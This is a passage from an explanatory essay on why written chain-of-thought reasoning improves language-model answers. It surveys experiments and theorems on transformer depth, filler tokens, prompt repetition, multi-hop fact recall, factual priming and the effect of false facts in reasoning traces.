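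Wei and colleagues also ran three control experiments on Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model. They changed the worked examples so that the model wrote something other than steps, or wrote the steps in the wrong place. The table gives accuracy in percent. MAWPS is a collection of easier word problems. In the last-letters task, the model joins the last letters of a person's two names. In the coin task, it says whether a coin is still heads up after two people each either flip it or leave it alone.

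| What LaMDA wrote | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |

Writing only an equation helped on easier problems, where the equation follows almost directly from the wording, but not on GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, a table-tennis player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. LaMDA wrote "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6", which takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points and also gets the arithmetic wrong. The expression equals 9, which happens to be the right answer. When LaMDA wrote the steps in words, it worked out 5 points for the second period and then 9 in total.

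To test whether extra tokens help regardless of their content, researchers had LaMDA write one dot for each character of the equation needed to solve a problem. The dots did not improve its answers, although some later models do benefit from filler text.

The answer-first version, in which the model writes its steps after the answer, tested whether worked solutions in the prompt help simply by bringing out knowledge the model has stored. They don't, since accuracy was about the same as when the model gave only the answer, or lower. But steps written after the answer can't affect it, so steps written before the answer may still help partly by getting the model to recall facts.

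### A fixed number of layers per token

Nearly all the language models in this research are transformers. A transformer passes every token through the same stack of layers. At each position, a layer combines the previous layer's outputs from that position and earlier ones. Results only move up the stack, so an operation that needs the result of another must happen in a higher layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can each depend on the one before. Widening the network lets it do more operations in parallel but doesn't raise this limit.

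Writing a token gets around this limit because the token is fed back into the first layer, so all the layers can build on that result. With *L* layers and *T* written tokens, the longest chain of operations grows from roughly *L* to roughly *L*(*T* + 1).

Suppose five cups are in a row with a ball under cup 1, and someone repeatedly swaps the cups in two positions. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap produces the second row of this table.

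| Positions swapped | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 | 3, 5 | 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's position | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one swap, so the work per entry is small and doesn't grow with the length of the list.

A model that has to answer at once could process one swap per layer, but it would run out of layers on a long list. It needs fewer layers if it combines the swaps in pairs. The first pair moves whatever is at position 1 to position 5, the second moves 5 to 2, the third moves 2 to 4, and the fourth moves 4 to 5. A second round combines the pairs into fours, and a third gives the complete rearrangement, which takes 1 to 5. The network can form all the pairs at the same time, but it has to work out where each pair sends all five positions, because the ball's position before the later pairs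 hasn't been computed yet. Eight swaps take three rounds and a thousand take ten, so the required depth still grows with the length of the list, though slowly.

Kojima and colleagues tested InstructGPT on a task much like this, in which people swap three objects and the model says who ends up with what. It got 31.3% right when it answered directly, which is about what guessing would give, and 52.4% when it wrote out steps first.

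In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on long sequences of shuffles of five items. Networks that answered directly mostly stayed near 20% accuracy, the level of guessing, while networks that wrote the intermediate arrangements could learn the task. Written steps also give a network more to learn from during training, which could have explained the difference. So the researchers trained other networks to predict the same intermediate arrangements without writing them down and reading them back. These did worse than the networks that wrote steps. But shallow networks trained to predict steps without writing them did well at moderate lengths on a task that can be done in parallel, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7.

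### What the theorems prove

Theorists compare a transformer with a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length. These circuits can use gates that take majority votes, and the number of gates can grow no faster than a power of the length. The class NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the length, as the pairing method does. Following a ball under five cups is among the hardest problems in NC¹, but fixed-depth shortcuts exist for three or four cups. Most of the proofs below assume the standard conjecture that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰.

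Under that assumption, Feng, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length or solve systems of linear equations of every size. Widening the network doesn't help unless its width grows faster than any power of the input length. The proof applies to networks that compute with a limited number of digits, and to arithmetic modulo a prime, so that every number is a single token.

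The researchers then constructed small transformers that solve both problems by writing out the steps. The one for arithmetic has five layers, and the one for equations has four. These sizes are enough for problems of any length, though the weights may have to change with the length.

How much a model writes also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that, for a question of *n* tokens, a number of steps proportional to log *n* adds little, and it identified no specific problem that those steps would make solvable. With about *n* steps, a transformer can imitate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and keeps track of one of a fixed number of states. The five cups are an example, because the only thing to remember is where the ball is. If the number of steps can be any power of *n*, transformers can solve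 exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The constructions in these proofs need idealized attention, which averages evenly over the tokens it selects and ignores the rest, and a small change to how the network normalizes its numbers.

Li and colleagues assumed that every number in the network has a fixed number of bits and that the network rounds after each addition, which is closer to real hardware. Without steps, such a network is even weaker, and cannot tell whether a long enough string contains an odd or even number of ones. With *T* steps, it can imitate any circuit of *T* gates by writing the output of one gate at each step. They say this explains why dots did not help LaMDA, since a dot does not record any gate's output. However, their theorem allows a different network for each input length.

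A later survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), reports the same pattern. Essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰, while transformers that can write a chain of thought can imitate any computer program if there is no limit on how much they write.

These theorems show what some setting of the weights could do, but not that training finds that setting. Feng and colleagues say that they studied what a network can express and left open how it generalizes. The impossibility results show that a network must fail at some input length, but that length may be far beyond any question people ask. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) shows that a transformer can solve one reasoning task without written steps if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. At that rate, a million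 swaps would take only 20 rounds of pairing, and large models have dozens of layers.

LaMDA's failure on the coin task therefore can't be due to a lack of layers. There were only two people to keep track of, and it still did no better than chance when it answered directly. Its training had not produced a reliable way of doing the task in one pass, though the larger PaLM could do it without steps.

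Step-by-step solutions seem easier to learn than answers alone. Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on a million examples each of arithmetic, equations and two other tasks that build up an answer from subproblems. Three-layer networks trained on written solutions were almost perfect on all four tasks, while networks with up to five layers trained only on the answers mostly scored below 60%. In arithmetic, a three-layer network trained on expressions with up to 15 operations still did well on expressions with 16 to 18. Wei and colleagues found that steps helped only models of about 100 billion parameters, but since these much smaller networks could use steps, that threshold probably reflects prompting in 2022 more than the size a network needs.

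### Facts that training text keeps apart

Limited depth doesn't explain some other gains well. The question about the climate of France's capital requires only two lookups, and Prystawski and colleagues attribute the difficulty to training text that covers each fact but seldom both together.

Suppose that frost tends to make roads icy and that icy roads tend to make buses late. Weather reports mention frost and ice, traffic reports mention ice and late buses, and no text mentions frost and buses together. Half of all nights have frost. The chance of ice is 0.9 after a frosty night and 0.1 otherwise. The chance of late buses is 0.8 with ice and 0.2 without. If frost affects the buses only through ice, then

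$$P(\text{late} \mid \text{frost}) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

A model that has learned both links but has never seen frost and buses together will tend to answer 0.5, which is how often buses are late in general. If it first writes whether there is ice, it uses only links it has learned. Nine times out of ten it writes that there is ice and gives a 0.8 chance of a late bus. Otherwise it gives 0.2, so its answers average to the correct 0.74.

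A single chain is noisy because it relies on one guess about the ice. The average squared error is 0.058 for the direct answer, 0.032 for one chain and 0.003 for the mean of ten chains. The advantage disappears when the links are weak. If the chances were 0.6 and 0.4 at both links, the true value would be 0.52, and the direct answer of 0.5 would be closer on average than even the mean of ten chains.

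Prystawski and colleagues tested this idea on artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables with random links between them. They trained a small ten-layer transformer on a million samples from each world. Each sample listed the values of only a few variables that were close together in the network of links. They also chose 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly linked, and kept the two variables in each pair from appearing in the same sample. They then gave the model the value of one variable in a pair and compared the probability it assigned to the other's value with the true probability.

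The model's answers, averaged over ten attempts, were much more accurate when it wrote the values of other variables first. It did about as well when it chose these variables itself as when the researchers supplied the best ones. Writing irrelevant variables didn't help. Writing steps also gave no real advantage when the samples showed nearly all the variables at once. It failed when the variables that appeared together had little influence on each other, because the model then had no reliable relationships to use.

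For related pairs that had appeared together in training, the same network's direct answers were almost exact. Ten layers were evidently enough, and for the other pairs the network lacked only training examples that contained both variables. In the shuffling experiments by Li and colleagues, the networks instead had too few layers, and they could not learn to answer directly even with an unlimited supply of examples with answers. Both explanations can therefore be right, because they apply to different problems.

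Local training combined with written steps was also efficient, giving very accurate probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A network trained on complete samples, including the pairs that the researchers had otherwise kept apart, needed more than three times as much training to do equally well with direct answers.

The researchers also proved that steps help in a simplified case, where the variables form a chain and the learner sees only neighbouring pairs. In the proof, an ideal learner gives every value of an unfamiliar variable the same probability. Real transformers instead based their predictions on how common each value was, as in the bus example, and the theorem doesn't explain why. The variables in the experiments were also yes-or-no facts, which leave out much of what language can do.

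### Two facts in one question

Questions that join two real facts are a natural test of the local-experience account. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022) examines questions whose two parts a model answers correctly when asked separately. The compositionality gap is the share of these questions that the model gets wrong when the parts are combined. If a model answers both parts of 200 questions correctly but only 150 of those questions in combined form, the gap is 25%.

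Self-ask prompting has the model write follow-up questions and answer them before it answers the original one. Given a question about the climate of France's capital, the model would write "What is the capital of France?", answer "Paris", and then write a question about the climate of Paris. Unlike self-talk, self-ask doesn't use fixed question openings, so the model bases its questions on the problem.

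The gap is hard to measure because a model can sometimes get the combined answer without combining the facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" without working out the year, because plenty of text mentions her together with that country. They therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

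*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning (2024)* avoids the problem by using invented facts. The researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on these facts, then asked questions that required combining them. The models answered well when they used a chain of thought. Without one, they failed to combine two invented facts, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The local-experience account predicts the failure but not the exception. Facts from fine-tuning may simply be harder to combine than facts from pretraining.

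Current models still have a large gap on real facts. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with reasoning switched off, on questions about facts from the database Wikidata. The models got 37 to 64% of two-fact questions right even though they knew both facts, a compositionality gap of 36 to 63%. With chains of four or more facts, accuracy was at most 12%. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names, the same models got at least 94% right on chains of up to three facts.

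The models can combine facts in one pass, but they do it much better when they can read the facts than when they have to recall them. One plausible reason is that a network looks up stored facts in particular layers. If it identifies Paris only in a late layer, it may already have passed the layers that store the city's climate. Writing "Paris" makes the name an input to the next pass, where those layers can use it.

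Even when the facts are in the prompt, models need a lot of training to learn to combine them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested newly trained models on a prompt that gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks when one of the second three was born. Guessing would get a third of the questions right. After a trillion tokens of training, only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

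The strongest models have improved a good deal at combining facts from memory. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) had models answer questions without writing any steps, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-fact questions correctly, Anthropic's Opus 4 answered 31% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini reached 34% on three-fact questions, and every model was at or near chance with four facts. The figures for Opus and Gemini include a boost from filler text, without which they scored 17% and 46% on the two-fact questions. Gemini's reasoning cannot be turned off, so Greenblatt started its answers for it and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, though there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

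Greenblatt also compared questions whose facts a model can look up in parallel with questions whose facts it has to look up in order. In one set, the model had to add two numbers, such as uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Without writing out steps, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. Another set used mostly the same facts but asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, so the model could not look up the element until it had done the addition. Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro to 36.0%.

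## Is it the content or the extra computation that helps?

When a model writes a chain of thought before answering, it adds words to its input and runs the network many more times. According to the content hypothesis, the words improve the answer because they contain a fact, a name or a partial result that the model can then use. The computation hypothesis is that the extra runs help, and almost any words would work.

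Experimenters can separate the effect of content from that of extra computation by replacing the chain of thought with filler, such as dots, a count from 1 to 300 or one repeated phrase. They then compare the model's answers with those it gives directly and those it gives after real text. If the model does better with filler than when it answers directly, information in the filler can't be the cause, because the filler is the same for every question. Worse answers with filler than with real text suggest that content matters too.

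That second inference needs care, because filler provides only part of the computation that written steps allow. At a filler position, the network can work out something about the question and store the result in a middle layer, where later positions can read it from the next layer up. But the next token will be a dot whatever the result is, so the result never returns to the first layer as it would if it were written out. In effect, filler makes the network wider but not deeper. When tracking a ball under swapped cups, filler could give the network more room to combine pairs of swaps, but it couldn't add another round of combining.

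Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) point out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that transformers with filler therefore still solve only problems in TC⁰, provided the filler's length grows no faster than a power of the input's length. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a sharper limit for one task, deciding whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones. The proof concerns an idealized transformer whose attention heads each read from a single position. This transformer can do the task with a number of written steps proportional to the string's length, but if it used filler instead, the amount needed would grow faster than any power of that length.

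### Models that had to learn to use filler

Writing dots before answering did not improve LaMDA's answers in 2022, and Pfau and colleagues report that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also answered no better after filler than they did directly. One possible reason is that training had not taught these models to make use of filler tokens.

*Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) tried to teach a model to use extra computation without writing any content. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on text with a special pause token inserted at random, and never required it to predict the pauses. They then fine-tuned it on nine tasks with 10 or 50 pauses after each question, ignoring its output until the last pause. It beat an ordinarily trained model on eight of the nine. The gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer appears in a given passage, and 8 points on CommonsenseQA,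 but only one point on GSM8K (from 7.5% to 8.5%). Scores also improved on two sets of closed-book questions.

Adding pauses only in fine-tuning produced smaller gains, on about five tasks, and worsened performance on GSM8K. Adding them only in pretraining, with none when the model answered, produced clear gains on just two tasks. So most of the benefit came from the delay before the answer, but the model had to learn how to use it during pretraining.

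Pfau and colleagues chose a task that suits filler. The input is a list of two-digit strings, and the model has to determine whether any three of them add up to zero in each digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in zero. A network can solve this with one dot for each pair of strings. Each dot adds its pair in one layer and checks for a matching third string in the next, without using the other dots' results. The answer position then checks whether any dot found a match.

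A four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters learned the task perfectly with dots. Without them, it did worse as the lists grew longer, even with five times as many training steps. But it learned to use the dots only because its training also included written solutions that went through the pairs in a fixed order. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from the dots.

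### Newer models gain without special training

That conclusion no longer holds. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer 907 fairly easy competition math problems immediately, with either filler or extra copies of the problem before the answer. The table gives the accuracy of some of these models in percent.

| Model | Problem once | With a count to 300 | Problem five times |
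|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |

Dots and nonsense Latin helped Opus 4.5 about as much as counting did. The prompt included a remark that the filler was there to give the models space to process the problem, and a reader suggested that this remark might be what helped. Greenblatt then tested the two separately. Opus scored 45.8% with only the remark, almost the same as with neither, and 50.4% with only the filler.

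Repeating the problem tests the computation hypothesis less cleanly than filler does, because it also lets tokens draw on more of the prompt. Each token in a transformer can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model processes the early words of a prompt without the later ones. In a second copy, every word can draw on the whole prompt. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) compared repetition with filler in seven models from before mid-2025. Repeating the prompt significantly raised accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and lowered it in none, while padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help. The biggest gains were on tasks designed to show the effect. In one, which asked for the 25th name in a list placed before the question, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%.

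The benefit of repetition mostly vanishes once a model writes out its reasoning. Leviathan and colleagues counted 5 gains, 1 loss and 22 ties from repetition when models were told to think step by step. They note that models often start their reasoning by restating the question anyway. In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repeating the question raised Qwen2.5-32B's average score by 3.1 points when it had to answer directly, and by 0.7 points with default prompts.

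Researchers can partly observe what happens inside a model as it processes filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on sums such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Filler placed before the question gave no gain, as one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question.

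The researchers then translated the network's internal state at each filler position into the token it most resembled. When a question asked for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, the first number tended to appear at early filler positions and the second at later ones, and the total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers usually still appeared, but the total did not. To check that the model used these states, the researchers copied the states at the filler positions from one question into another that differed only in the fact to recall. In 13% of cases with 100 dots, the model then gave the other question's answer. In many more cases, it ranked that answer much higher than before.

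Brauer and colleagues also compared filler with written steps on the equations. With filler, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as in a direct answer, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the idea that filler lets a model do more computation in parallel, while written steps let it do more in sequence.

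This doesn't explain every gain from filler. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried 17 kinds of filler on 13 models and found gains of up to 13 points, but which kinds helped varied with the model, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. On one multiplication task, the gain remained when they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything earlier in the input. The network can't have worked on the question at those positions, so the gain must have had another cause, perhaps a change in how the answer position spread its attention. Filler can also lower accuracy. Lists of animals or fruits reduced one Qwen model's accuracy on multiplication to nearly zero, because it stopped giving short answers. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), ordinary characters raised accuracy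 on multiple-choice questions by up to 12.4 points, but long runs of the token that programs use to pad short inputs severely lowered it for most of the models.

These gains are all much smaller than the gain from written reasoning in mathematics. Opus 4.5 solved about 91% of Greenblatt's competition problems when it could reason first, compared with 51% with filler. For such problems, the content of the text also seems to matter more than its length. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) sampled many solutions per problem from 25 models and paired short and long solutions that followed the same plan, with the long one at least 50% longer. For 13 reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the longer solutions were 0.5 points less accurate. DeepSeek's distilled models were an exception, as their longer solutions were about 2 points more accurate.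 Extra text that only elaborated or restated made no difference, but extra text that checked a result was more common in pairs where the longer solution did better. In a separate experiment with all the numbers masked in rewritten solutions, wordier versions still helped somewhat, but filler of the same length gave none of that benefit.

### One fact, with and without reasoning

Questions that need a single stored fact provide a different test, because they have no steps to write out. Gekhman and colleagues, who found that reasoning traces helped Gemini recall facts, used such questions to measure the effects of computation and content separately.

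Their models are hybrids, so the same weights answer with reasoning on or off. One set of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA-Verified, consists of realistic and deliberately hard factual questions. The other takes 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" The researchers drew 100 answers per question in each mode and computed pass@k. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are right, the estimate for one question is

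$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 5 out of 100 answers are right, pass@1 is 0.05, pass@10 is about 0.42 and pass@100 is 1. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@*k* with a large *k* measures whether a model can produce the right answer at all, but someone who already knows that answer has to pick it out.

Reasoning raised pass@1, and often raised pass@k more at large *k*. It nearly doubled some pass@k values for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. About 10% of the questions in that set need several steps. These did not gain more than the simple ones, though there were too few of them for a firm comparison. Splitting a question into parts is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

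The researchers tested filler on Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing each reasoning trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then having the model answer. Accuracy was 0.206 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.457 on EntityQuestions with reasoning switched off, and 0.262 and 0.554 with the filler.

Part of this improvement could come from having reasoning mode on, since the model may have seen more of that mode in training. To test this, the researchers left the mode on but wrote the filler phrase only once, and the model did worse than with the full-length filler. When asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, it gave a wrong year both with reasoning off and with a single phrase, but gave the right year, 2018, with the long filler. In its real reasoning trace for that question, the model had only restated the question and planned a web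 search it couldn't run.

On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew, with small fluctuations, until the input was about 2,048 tokens long, and declined steadily at 4,096 and beyond. Filler did not match real reasoning at any length.

How far filler fell short of real traces depends on the measure. In a later analysis of nearly the same questions, single answers after real traces were right 27.9% and 56.9% of the time, so filler seems to have supplied well over half of the single-answer gain. The comparison across filler lengths averages over all values of *k* up to 100, giving the largest values the most weight. Content probably matters most for answers that a model rarely produces directly.

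### Recall by related facts

Gekhman and colleagues call the effect of related facts in a trace "factual priming". When they gave Gemini such facts with reasoning off, in the test described earlier, they had to keep the list from giving away the answer. They used a language model to remove every statement that linked the question to the correct answer or to Gemini's original answer, if that was different. It kept statements that mentioned the answer in some other connection.

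The facts led to considerably higher pass@k than a control text of the same length, which repeated "There is no factual information in the context." The model did better still when reasoning was on and the same facts replaced its reasoning trace. On EntityQuestions, it then matched full reasoning with far less text. A stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer reduced the benefit, but the remaining facts still beat the control.

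In one question, the researchers asked Gemini to name the tenth king of Nepal. It wrongly answered "Jitari Malla" with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and correctly answered "Birendra". The researchers then deleted the statement about the tenth king from that list and gave Gemini the statements about the other nine, with reasoning off. Gemini again answered "Birendra". When they gave it the control text instead, it named the seventh king.

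This is much like the student who can find the tenth decimal of π only by reciting the digits. Text about Nepal's kings probably often lists them in order, so after nine names the tenth is a likely continuation, even though the nine names don't contain it. This case is unusually favourable because few questions have an answer that comes next in a well-known list.

A model may need such help with a fact it has stored because storing a fact and retrieving it from a given wording are, at least in part, separate things to learn. For example, a model trained on sentences like "The capital of X is Y" may complete that sentence but fail after "The capital of X:". Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this at small scale in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They trained one model on facts in five forms like these and another on the same facts as plain statements, then taught both some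 new facts as statements only. Both could complete the new statements, but they differed sharply when asked for the new facts in the other forms. Related facts may help by bringing the input closer to the text in which the model learned the answer.

### When the recalled facts are false

A model that recalls its own supporting facts can also invent them. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check every fact in 100 traces per question. They excluded traces that had no facts or had a fact the search couldn't confirm or refute. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct.

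| | Correct answers after clean traces | Correct answers after traces with a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

The researchers checked 20 of the verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them. But under the instructions, a fact counted as incorrect if the search found no evidence for it, so some obscure but true facts may have been labeled false.

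A bigger problem is that hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, even if neither causes the other. Suppose a model answers easy questions correctly 80% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time, whatever its trace contains. If easy questions make up 80% of the traces without false facts but only 30% of the traces with them, accuracy is 68% for the first group and 38% for the second, a gap of 30 points even though the false facts have no effect on the answers.

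Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten clean traces and ten traces with a false fact, then plotted the share of correct answers after traces with a false fact against the share after clean traces. If false facts had no effect, the points should scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, which the researchers interpret as a systematic gap. If the lines pass near zero, a model that answers a question correctly half the time after clean traces would do so about 42% of the time after traces with a false fact. This difference is much smaller than the one in the pooled figures, so question difficulty probably accounts for a large part of the pooled difference.

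Even this smaller gap may be partly an artefact, because noise in the estimates on the horizontal axis makes an ordinary regression line too flat. If the true shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each clean share came from only ten traces, the expected slope would be 0.83 even if false facts had no effect. With 50 clean traces per question, it would be 0.96. Many questions probably had more than ten clean traces, so noise may explain only some of the flattening. The average difference within questions would be better evidence than the slope.

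Comparing traces for the same question also can't show whether false facts cause wrong answers. A model may settle on a wrong candidate early and then write false facts that fit it, so the false facts would be a result of the error. Researchers can test this by changing the text and keeping everything else the same. In the CAGE experiments, misleading explanations written by the researchers halved the system's accuracy. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) replaces the correct answer in a trace with a wrong name from one of the input documents, and models often copied the wrong name into their answer. False text can therefore cause wrong answers. However, these edits planted a wrong conclusion or an argument for one, and a false side fact in the middle of a trace may do less harm.

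Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy would improve if the model answered only from its better traces. On SimpleQA-Verified, a trace chosen at random led to the right answer 27.9% of the time, a trace that contained facts 30.2%, and a trace whose facts were all correct 31.3%. On EntityQuestions the figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. Two-thirds of the total gain on SimpleQA-Verified came from choosing traces that contained any facts, which requires no fact-checking. The rest required a checker with web search, and a system with web search could look up the answer itself. The result is more useful as a suggestion for training, where a program could reward traces with correct facts.

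### Stored but not recalled

All of this assumes that models store many facts that they can't produce when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which shares two researchers with Gekhman's study, measures how many. It uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the point where the last part of the fact appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They turned reasoning off and counted a fact as stored if the model got more than half of eight attempts right on either task.

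A fact had to pass a harder test to count as known. The model had to answer each of four questions about it correctly more than half the time. For example, two differently worded questions asked where Oasis first played, and two asked which band first played at the Boardwalk.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. With reasoning, they failed to recall only 11 or 12%. Across the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall without reasoning, and at most 20% of the facts it had not stored. If reasoning worked mainly by educated guessing, it should have recovered more of the facts that were not stored.

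Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many facts from little-read articles as from popular ones (94.5% against 99.5%), but it directly recalled only 63% of the stored facts from little-read articles, compared with 85% from popular ones. Reasoning added 20 points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones. Nearly all models did worse on reverse questions, such as which band played at the Boardwalk, than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list. They had therefore evidently stored the link in both directions.

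The paper also tests whether the better pass@k could come from more varied guesses. The reasoning models gave the right answer more consistently across attempts with reasoning on, which is the opposite of what more varied guessing would produce.

The measured gap between storage and recall comes partly from how the two are defined. A model counts as storing a fact if it succeeds once in a helpful context, but as failing to recall it if it misses one of four questions. About a hundred words of an article can also make an answer guessable, although the researchers tried to exclude such cases. It is harder to explain the difference in how often reasoning recovers stored and unstored facts by the definitions alone.

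A later study, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), found that a much smaller hint can be enough. Across 16 open models, supplying only the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens. A random first token made the answers worse.

The first token of an answer is a hint. A model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without having stored the fact. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions of the same type and tested each one twice, once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's. They chose pairs in which the model had given the two tokens about equal probability. The four models they tested continued the correct token more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, compared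 with 50% by chance. The models therefore had some information about the right answer, though often not much.

Models could reach most of the same answers by reasoning without the hint, but not reliably in one attempt. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, at least one of 16 sampled chains of thought was right on 77% of the errors that the first token had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. In a related comparison, Gemma 3 models wrote a single chain of thought by greedy decoding, and their accuracy stayed well below their accuracy with the first token alone.

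## Can the text help without being sound reasoning?

A chain of thought can improve an answer without being a valid argument for it. For example, it might mention the right answer more often than the wrong ones. An early hint came from Self-talk, where people rated only about 40% of the clarifications that had corrected an answer as helpful. Later researchers tested the idea more directly, first on logic puzzles and then by giving models reasoning that the researchers knew was wrong.

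### Puzzles that GPT-2 answered by counting

Betz, Richardson and Voigt (2021), in *Thinking Aloud*, had GPT-2 write about logic puzzles before answering them. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter version without further training, as both generator and answerer. Each puzzle in their ChainRuler set has one fact and several rules in random order. In simplified wording, one puzzle goes:

- Empty people are innocent.
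- Green people are loud.
- Loud people are guilty.
- Jill is green.

GPT-2 has to choose between "Jill is guilty", "Jill is not guilty" and "Jill is innocent". Jill is green, so she is loud, so she is guilty. The rule about empty people is a distractor. The researchers chose the endings of distractors at random, so some point to a wrong answer and others to the right one.

Some puzzles also require using a rule backwards, which logicians call contraposition. In one, Lily is blue, blue people are careful, careful people are loud, and people who aren't generous aren't loud. It follows that Lily is loud, so she must be generous.

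A program chose the answer to which GPT-2 gave the highest probability. GPT-2 apparently favoured the answer that appeared most often at the end of a rule, rather than following the rules. When many distractors pointed to wrong answers, it did much worse than the 33% expected from guessing. Its accuracy didn't change when the researchers replaced the first half of every rule with unrelated or nonsensical conditions, which made the puzzles impossible to solve by logic. In Lily's puzzle, two distractors end in "not generous" and no rule ends in "generous", so counting gives the wrong answer.

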